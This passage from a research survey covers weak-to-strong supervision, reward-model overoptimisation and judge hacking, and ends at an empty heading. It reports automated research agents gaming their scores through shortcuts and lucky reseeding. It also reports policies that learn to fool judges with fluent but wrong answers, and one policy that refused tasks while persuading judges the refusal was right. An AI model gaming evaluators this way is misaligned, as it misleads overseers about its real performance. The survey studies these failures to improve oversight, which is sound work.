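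Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Suggesting a different starting direction to each agent helped. Without this, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human result.

Many of their methods relied on what the student had already learned. One with a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that distinguished good responses from bad ones. It then gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

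The agents' methods worked less well on tasks outside the original search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives results for two of the methods. The best had a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, which was still about double the human result. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 for mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

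The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, where another had reached 0.97. It corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to be much use. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preferences might have worked.

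The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, one agent ran the programs to find out which were correct. Another worked out which language model had probably written each program and used that model's success rate. Agents also resubmitted the same method with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. The researchers disqualified the shortcuts they found. Limiting submissions prevented this kind of gaming only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

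Although the agents never saw the correct labels, the server used them to calculate every score, so the whole search depended on them. On a task that nobody can check, there would be no PGR to guide it. Developers would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on the others. The result for mathematics is encouraging, but those for code and Sonnet 4 show that even a move to another checkable task can fail. (Later work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also relies on failures that researchers can measure.)

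A method can also rely on correct answers in a less obvious way. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had the weak model comment on the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition problems, a gain of two problems, with comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. To train the strong model on such comments, the researchers kept only those that led to a correct revised answer. This filtering requires someone to know the correct answer, even though the weak model doesn't.

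### Mistakes that teacher and student share

In theory, a student should gain most where it doesn't share its teacher's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

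If two models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

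Researchers trained 12 pairs of teacher and student models on 15 language tasks. The less similar the two models were before training, the more the student improved (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Differences in accuracy between teacher and student explained part of this, and controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35.

Students also learned things from their teachers that training on correct labels had not brought out. On test questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. The usual ceiling may therefore be too low. Training on correct labels improved the students' accuracy by 11.2 points on average, but a student that also got right every question its teacher did would have gained 14.1 points. Weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss improved accuracy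 by 7.4 points.

Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. This would matter for AI judges as well as for training, because all nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model scored 41%.

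If this continues, replacing a human supervisor with a capable AI system could mean asking it to notice mistakes it would make itself. The evidence is only a correlation, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. A direct test would be to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable, and nobody has done that yet.

A strong model can also go wrong where its weak teacher is uncertain. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the strong model assigned the right answer a probability below 25% while the weak model assigned it one between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure involves only confidence and doesn't show intent to deceive.

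They tried four combinations of training methods on two datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 45.7% of the strong model's errors were of this kind when both models had learned through reinforcement learning, compared with less than 2% for each of the other three combinations. On the second dataset, the share was highest, at 16.2%, when the weak model had instead learned by imitating preferred answers. So the way the weak model was trained seems to affect where the strong model makes confident mistakes.

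The share of such errors was generally higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, so this variation might serve as a warning sign. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory because they have only eight settings, all with Llama models. A developer could at least use the teacher's uncertainty to decide where to look for better labels. That uncertainty would not reveal mistakes that teacher and student both make with confidence, and the measured share of errors also excludes them.

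### How closely small models resemble people

The tests can exaggerate how well people would do as teachers, because people and small models make different mistakes. In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded copying. This may be because capable models generally resist bad labels, which would be reassuring, or only because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to predict.

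Human mistakes could be much easier for a strong model to imitate than a weak model's mistakes, because learning from human writing gives models a lot of practice predicting what people say. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In their early experiments with artificial mistakes, students outperformed their teachers by less when the mistakes were easy to imitate, although the confidence loss could still help.

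The student models may also have been trained on good answers before the experiment began, since their pretraining data very probably included questions like those in the science tasks, along with answers by competent people. The weak teacher then only has to draw out what the student already learned from that text. No such text exists when a system works out something that no person knows, and weak labels might be much less effective at drawing out that knowledge.

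Burns and colleagues tested this by having an old image classifier, AlexNet, teach models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The students still did much better than AlexNet, so a student can beat its teacher without having seen human answers to the task. However, people are good at recognising objects in pictures, and the teacher was again a machine.

The analogy could also be too pessimistic. The weak models in most of these experiments label each example once, without help, whereas people can take more time, question the system or use other AI systems to check its work. Burns and colleagues think such assistance would complement weak-to-strong training by giving the student better labels to start from.

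Even with better labels, researchers would have to find out whether the student had learned the right thing. EleutherAI argues that doing so requires a more reliable source of correct answers than unaided human judgement. Burns and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by having third-graders, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest models. The labels would then contain human mistakes, and adults could check the answers.

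## Training a model against a judge that stays fixed

A fixed test can't show how accurate an evaluator will remain once a policy is being trained to get higher scores from it. Researchers often study this by training a policy against an evaluator they never update, then checking the results with a second measure not used in training.

### A score that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers for training and testing smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

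The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, a simple formula fitted the curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the evaluator's errors then reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. By the time d reaches 4, the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with β × ln d in place of β × d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

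Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher and fell more slowly. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

A larger policy didn't make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores grew by almost the same amount. But two sizes are too few to show a trend. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator actively, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes human judges would make, because the gold model is correct by definition.

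Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much the number of comparisons matters. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of K or ln M, whichever was smaller, where K is the KL divergence that training allows and M is the number of comparisons. More comparisons make it safe to train harder, but the returns diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%.

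The rise and fall also appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

A gold model can itself be unreliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a model with 120 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, every policy eventually scored badly with the gold judge, and using a larger judge only delayed this. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the policies' scores from the gold judge kept improving too.

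The researchers then read the answers and found that one policy had learned to refuse its tasks and persuade the judge that refusing was right. This also worked on the gold judge and on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of improvement only if what fools the training judge doesn't also fool the gold judge.

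### How the pass rate separates from the truth

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou compared the verdicts with a check of the final answers against an answer key, which neither the judge nor the training process could use.

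The judge's pass rate is the share of answers it accepts, whether they are right or wrong:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Before training, 20.9% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones:

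0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap, which is how far the judge overstates the policy's success:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The judge rejects 3.6% of correct answers, which is its false-negative rate. Before training, the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.507.

Training raised the pass rate to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two grew to 73.5 percentage points because the judge accepted about 91% of the wrong answers. About 21% of the answers it accepted were correct, down from 28% before training.

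To check that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou had the original model score answers to 128 test questions from before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. The new wrong answers were fluent and well organised but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than the old ones. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval. This raised accuracy by 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the problem.

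Even a judge that accepts everything can't accept more than 100% of the wrong answers, so the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. This is true of any judge by arithmetic alone. It is still useful, because it shows where there is room for a large gap:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
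| School mathematics, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| School mathematics, 4B model, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Factual questions, 4B model | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The largest gaps appeared when Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and told it to return only a short structured answer. These artificial restrictions kept its accuracy low on questions it could normally solve. Zhou used them to imitate a policy near the limit of its ability, which would often be wrong even without restrictions. When the model could reason, the gaps were much smaller, and on the factual questions the judge slightly understated its success.

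The same problem can appear without the restriction if the task is hard for the model. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason normally and write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then kept the one the judge rated highest. The gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 58.8 points with 16, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Errors that other judges also accept

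Using a different judge, or several, might seem an obvious way to catch these errors. Zhou had other models score the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. None of them had taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
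| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the combined panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. If its members had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers in the run shown. Instead, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. This fits Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

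Using the panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's accuracy didn't improve.

Reward hacking didn't occur in every run, however. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three runs and stayed about the same in the other two. Accuracy didn't change in any of the five.

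### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it has to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge told only to recalculate and reject doubtful answers still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. Making it write down its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer also accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of correct ones.

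This second version also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Removing the false reward stopped the hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy relies on the judge's own ability. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. To accept a wrong answer, it must make the same mistake itself, so:

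false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy at solving the problems

The judge solved 93% of these problems, which would limit the rate to 7% if it worked independently. The rate under the weaker instruction was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently, regardless of its instructions.

If the judge can solve only 10% of the problems, the limit on how often it accepts a wrong answer is 90%, which is almost no protection. The real rate might be much lower, because on an open question the judge's wrong answer will often differ from the model's. But the judge accepts a correct answer only when it finds that answer itself, so it would reject about 90% of correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that can only guess would accept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its verdicts would contain no information.

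The remedy failed in this way in Zhou's programming experiment. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge with 14 billion parameters did barely better than the one with 8 billion.

In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, got about 20% right. The remedy worked there because the judge was far better at the task than the policy, whereas people judging a superhuman system would be worse at the task than the system. The remedy also requires answers that can match exactly, and essays and business plans have no obvious equivalent. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with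 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of its advantage may come from having more room to reason.

### Judge quality or the judge's lead over the policy

A judge might fail because it is bad at judging, or because the policy is too capable for it to judge. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various frozen judges on school mathematics. Wang ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times. The judges gave each solution a yes or no without reasoning first or seeing the correct answer.

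Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here are five of the pairings:

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Policy's accuracy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 33%, 2% |
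| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.677 | 56%, 98% | 61%, 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 22%, 54% | 61%, 61% |

No pairing improved the policy's average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage of training, and weak judges made it much worse. To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of the remaining room for false positives the policy had used up:

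depth of hacking = (later rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between depth and judge quality was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool better judges less thoroughly. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

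Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance also count against the idea that the judge's lead over the policy determines how quickly reward hacking develops. In one, the smaller policy was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge had the greater lead over its policy, yet reward hacking reached the chosen threshold 3.5 times sooner in that pairing. But Wang calculates the lead from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so the two explanations overlap, and 12 pairings are too few to separate them statistically.

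Size alone didn't determine a judge's resistance. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang also trained both policies on the true answers to test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance. The judge's reward therefore explains why the larger policy failed to improve, but the smaller one might have learned little from any reward in such a short run.

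Some of the apparent progress during training was also misleading. The share of correct answers among the policies' random training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy gave the answer it already favoured more often, and that answer did not detectably improve.

The experiment provides very little evidence about judges weaker than the policy. Only one judge had fewer parameters than its policy, and it came from a different model family and solved about as many problems (58.5%, against the policy's 61%). The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but the same policy had done the same to a larger judge, so a weaker judge could not have done noticeably worse.

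*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better example. In the baseline for its debate experiment, a policy much larger than its frozen judge quickly overtook it at mathematics. The policy's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Reward hacking was faster with a weaker judge. A judge can therefore be useful for a while after the policy overtakes it, but a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

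### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Wang's results suggest choosing the judge that best separates right answers from wrong ones in a test. But all the judges in those results were general-purpose models with no training as evaluators, and the rule is less reliable for judges that developers have trained to evaluate.

In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones in fixed tests but more vulnerable to reward hacking during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even when a small judge compared school mathematics solutions with the true answers, its scores still climbed steeply after the policy's real accuracy had peaked. When the training method was changed to favour policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes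 in the policy, a weaker judge produced the same result as a stronger one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw exploitation only on hard problems and found that a judge's accuracy in fixed tests was a poor guide to whether it would happen.

The most detailed comparison is in creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on stories that Reddit users had voted for, supplied the training labels and rated the finished policies.

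The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against a judge that gave only a verdict produced the better policy. The average difference between the policies' best Elo ratings was 126 points. On the scale used in chess, that would mean the higher-rated policy wins about two-thirds of comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge also produced a better policy than a later version, although the earlier one was right on 79.2% of test pairs and the later one on 82.3%.

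Making the judge larger helped even when it was already bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a best rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies tended to peak earlier when trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had no such effect, although they measured progress by KL divergence instead of training steps.

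It is unclear why reasoning judges did worse here when they had seemed to help in Liu and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When they skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies hacked the reasoning judges in the usual way. The verdict-only judges in the creative-writing study also learned by a different method from the reasoning judges, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap between them.

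The result may not reflect the quality of the stories either. Like the judges used in verdict-only training, the gold judge gave only verdicts, and it may have shared some of their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of those settings, 94% of the highly rated policy's stories began with the same line.

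### When the judge rejects good answers

Most of these experiments look for wrong answers that a judge accepts. A judge can also damage a policy by rejecting correct answers, which the last term in the formula for the judge–truth gap covers.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models didn't learn caution, so they made the judges stricter. One strict judge gave Rome a 96% chance of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because it accepted only answers it scored above 98%.

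Of the 750 training questions, a Llama model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, when asked questions it hadn't seen in training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. It still knew most of them, since it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

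To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance fixed all the other verdicts and set those 12 by hand. When none of the 12 was a rejection, the Llama model refused 31% of the questions about former states' capitals that it could answer correctly. Changing four to rejections raised this to 85%, and changing all 12 raised it to 97%. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because a strict judge makes a model refuse more questions of some kinds and fewer of others. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, since most of them also tended to reject answers about former states.

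Correct judgements about individual answers had much less influence on new questions. Even training with the answer key, or with a far stronger judge, corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, this mostly affected the model's answers to that question. Yue and Vance argue that a model can't consult the judge when it meets a new question, so all it keeps from training is its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question. When they used no judge and rewarded the model for the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on, they got almost the same results as with the answer key.

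## Updating the evaluator as the model improves

A frozen evaluator falls behind partly because the policy stops producing the kind of work that the evaluator learned to score. *EvoRS* (2026), a proposal for training on open-ended tasks, argues that for this reason developers must keep changing the reward system along with the policy, rather than settling it before training. But updating an evaluator requires labels for the new work, and the results depend largely on where those labels come from.

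### A model that grades its own answers

One option is to let the policy label its own work, which avoids paying people for new labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge. The researchers first trained it on 3,200 good answers written by people and 1,630 sample gradings that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and the improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

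Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became slightly better at judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs, although it had seen no new human gradings. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. It improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected the improvement to level off.

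The gains levelled off quickly in later experiments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a control on answer length. The win rates over four rounds were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 points. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a similar method on another Llama 3 model, whose win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%, though reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop.

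*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addressed this by training the judge as well. The model compared pairs of its own judgements and learned to prefer the one it considered more accurate. This raised the final win rate to 39.4%, but the model soon became biased towards judgements that gave higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its average score for answers from the original, unchanged model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The final judge agreed with GPT-4 about its own best and worst answers 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the model that had received no further training in judging.

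These methods take their labels from the model they are meant to improve. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied rewards based on a model's own confidence and found that errors in the rewards accumulated and increasingly favoured wrong answers. *J-Zero* (2026) is designed to avoid this by never training its judge on labels that depend on the judge's own verdicts. Some of its labels come from pairing an ordinary answer with one built up through subtasks and assuming the second is better. This may usually be true, but nobody checks individual pairs.

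### Fresh critiques from an expert

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks where experts can still judge a model's work but have time to review only a small part of it. In the paper's two settings, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for research proposals in AI alignment.

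The policy model also served as a cheap proxy judge. A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans) stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it out of 100. Training directly on around 100,000 of the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The researchers used these gains as the ceiling for PGR.

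Training on the proxy alone recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points, before the expert's scores began to fall. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers used the expert to find out when to stop. Their own method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps if the proxy is robust enough.
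3. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then continue training.

They tried two main ways of doing the update, and compared the number of expert judgements with what direct training on the expert's scores would need:

| How the proxy changes | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 8% of the gap | 39% |
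| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A strong model wrote the new instructions by turning ten graded examples into a rubric for the proxy to follow. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and combined the three that best matched the expert's judgement. The first update helped with the stories, but later ones added almost nothing. For the plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

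By the later updates, training had changed the stories so much that even a new rubric generally agreed with the expert less than rubrics had at the start. The proxy also gave nearly every story close to its top score. Reinforcement learning works from differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so the policy can't learn much from a proxy that scores every answer about the same. Ye and Benton think that the longer a policy trains against a proxy, the harder it becomes to correct the proxy through instructions alone. Choosing examples on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most didn't help.

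Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights instead of its instructions. In the story setting, it needed thousands of critiques at the start, since a small number made the proxy agree less with the expert. The written critiques were essential. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as many expert judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. But a proxy trained on critiques with the scores removed did as well as one trained on both. A critique gives the expert's reasons for liking a story, while many different reasons could lead to the same score.

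It also mattered which stories the critiques were about. The researchers restarted training from the original policy using the proxies from different rounds. The policy reached the ceiling with the proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with the one from the first, which had learned only from the original policy's stories. At the start of training, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well, so testing them on the original policy's work would not have shown a developer which would keep working as the policy improved.

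This is good evidence that a small amount of fresh expert judgement can keep a weak evaluator useful, although the researchers ran each method only once or twice. But the expert was much stronger than both the policy and the proxy, and the researchers measured success by the expert's own scores, so the results would not reveal its mistakes. Direct training on the expert eventually made the policy's outputs lose their variety, and the researchers had to stop it early by hand. The method needs far fewer expert judgements, but it still needs an expert who can tell good work from bad.

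### From expert-graded proofs to harder ones

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to extend expert judgement to mathematical proofs that the experts had not graded. Their system writes proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software can't process, so they trained a language model, called a verifier, to judge them.

Experts began by grading a sample of proofs as 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to describe a proof's faults and predict its grade:

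reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing the faults. The experts therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers used these grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported faults are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before.

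Next, they trained a policy to write proofs and assess them honestly:

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A hopeless proof earns the policy 0.24 if it comes with a correct explanation of what is wrong, and nothing if it comes with a claim that the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

As the policy improved, the verifier more often missed its mistakes on a single reading, and experts needed longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

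1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and a majority vote decides whether to believe it.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade pass this check, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no reported fault passes, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to an expert.

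The procedure exploits the fact that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Repetition also helps. A verifier with a 10% chance of noticing a flaw on each reading has a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once in 64 independent readings. But a verifier that can't recognise the flaw will miss it every time. The proof then enters the training data as a correct one, and the next verifier learns to accept the same mistake.

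In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs, which it found by writing and revising many candidates for each problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. These expert-graded results are more convincing than the paper's comparisons of single attempts, which the system's own verifier graded.

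So a verifier can improve beyond its original human labels without becoming less accurate, at least in competition mathematics. Experts made this possible by grading the first proofs and the first analyses. They could also still have caught errors in the automatic labels, which they couldn't do for proofs they can't follow.

There is also some evidence that current verifiers struggle before that point. On the advanced proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected an invalid proof for the right reason only 55.8% of the time. Two other models recognised more than 95% of the valid proofs but less than a third of the invalid ones. If verifiers like these were used for automatic labelling, they would mark many wrong proofs as correct, unless repeated readings caught errors that a single reading missed.

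### A judge that forgot what failure looks like

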